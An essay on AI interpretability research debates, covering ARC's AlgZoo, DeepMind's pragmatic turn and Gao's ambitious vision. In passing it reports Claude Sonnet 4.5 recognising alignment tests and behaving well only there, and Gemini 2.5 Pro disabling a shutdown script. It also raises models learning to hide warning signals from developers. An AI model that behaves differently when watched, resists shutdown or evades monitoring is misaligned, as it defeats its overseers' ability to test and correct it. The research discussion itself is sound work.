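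The remaining dispute was about how ARC's work relates to real networks. Vaintrob asked what independence assumption would describe the parts of an image model that recognise the random texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no guess, and he thought a healthy field would have at least a few. Hilton accepted that ARC should look for concrete cases that would either convince other people or make ARC give up its intuitions. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, written in early 2025, Vaintrob took back part of his criticism of the theory, but he still didn't think ARC's results were exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He also wanted more experiments.

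ARC has since set itself public tests, and it is failing some of them. It can't yet explain the larger AlgZoo networks, and variations of sampling won the first round of its contest. These tests meet Hilton's condition better than they meet Vaintrob's, because the networks either have random weights or are tiny.

### The pragmatic turn

A year later, interpretability researchers were debating similar questions among themselves. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on related tasks in current models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been growing more pessimistic about the ambitious version of interpretability since mid-2024, according to his MATS profile.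 Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had was "probably dead".

The team's main evidence was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let them do. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier using a few sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. However, the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person.

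Its example of a good project came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in alignment tests because it had become good at recognizing them. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in activation space that represented this awareness, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The researchers had used the model's internals to fix a safety test while understanding very little about how those internals worked.

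DeepMind's researchers also found that they could investigate some problems without access to a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether it should finish its task first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team suspects that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It attributes interpretability's successes to the legible part and is willing to ignore the tail or only put limits on its effect. This is probably its deepest difference from ARC. Reading five neurons in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network wasn't enough to tell how often the network makes mistakes, and a rare catastrophe could just as easily depend on the messy part.

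### The case for ambition

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made the opposite case that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print messages, which each give a little information and together can mislead. He compared ambitious interpretability to using a proper debugger, which lets programmers see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects understanding to stay useful longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

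He argued that ambitious research can measure its progress too. The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues trained models whose weights are mostly zero, and found circuits in them for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that use about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since these models were built to be easy to read. Gao also conceded that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

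In a reply, one commenter questioned whether the goal was coherent. A person can't hold all the detail of a large AI in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require an argument that no hidden structure in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little difference between pragmatic researchers and ambitious ones who settle for merely good arguments. Self-repair makes even good arguments hard to construct, because when an experimenter removes one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what the removed part did.

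Another commenter argued that the pragmatic approach is limited because developers who use a warning signal to change a model also encourage it to hide whatever triggers the signal. The commenter thought a full understanding of the model might be less vulnerable to this problem and would help developers correct the cause.

Neither manifesto names ARC in its text, though Gao lists several allied programmes, including Anthropic's circuit tracing and theories borrowed from statistics and physics. But one of his two measures of progress is causal scrubbing, which Redwood developed under ARC's influence. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* named Christiano among the few who had once aimed at fundamental scientific progress on alignment. The commenter feared that asking every project for a plan of impact would discourage such work, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said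 in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

### Why ARC answered

ARC presented AlgZoo as a response to this debate. It shared the ambitious camp's goal but not its preference for enormous models. It also adopted a task that anyone can score and a simple baseline to beat, as the pragmatists want. Hilton added that ARC cares more about applications, such as estimating rare outputs, than about understanding for its own sake, so partial success could be useful.

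DeepMind's team could still object that a finding on a toy model may reflect a quirk of that model, which is why it holds such work to a higher standard. This concern is a good reason to distrust a success on AlgZoo, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a failure.

ARC also avoids the objection that no person can understand a whole AI at once, because its explanations are meant for algorithms. But ARC must therefore define an explanation precisely enough for an algorithm to find one, a step that Gao's programme can postpone.

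### Which facts matter for alignment

A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete explanation of a model, from either tradition, wouldn't show which facts about the model matter. In the reader's view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they intend and the situation they are in. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful or negligent, depending on facts found in neither the instruction nor the model. Similarly, to judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we would need to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken and whether the employee could have asked. The reader accepted that explanations could help verify narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible step without confirmation.

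Circuit analysis faces a similar problem. The 2023 essay against interpretability gives the hypothetical example of a feature that responds to guns. Finding this feature could mean that the system is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a dangerous gun.

Christiano's answer, given to a different reader, is to use the estimator to find the probability of an outcome, such as the chance that a chess program wins or that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. A mechanism then matters to the extent that it changes that probability, and nobody has to label parts of the network as good or bad.

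Somebody still has to choose which outcome to ask about. For the employee, we might ask how likely the manager is to object after a full review, but an employee who could deceive the reviewers would score well. Christiano proposes asking about a tougher investigation, in which people shut down all the AI systems and look into everything at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to questions like this would give developers most of what they need, though he calls the approach far from bulletproof.

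ARC now plans to explain everything a network computes. In 2024 it expected this to be too hard and planned to concentrate on behaviours that could be catastrophic. It also suspected that some regularities, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, might have no explanation beyond the observed average. ARC recommends Matolcsi's criticisms to readers interested in objections to its plans. The chess example comes up again in a comment on his *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now thinks it should be able to deduce, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning.

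Even a complete explanation wouldn't tell developers what to ask. Christiano plans to start with computations, where the question has an exact meaning, then move to things that people can observe and easily define. After that, ARC would turn to facts like the presence of a diamond, which cause what people observe but have no good definition. The manager's intentions are even harder to define.
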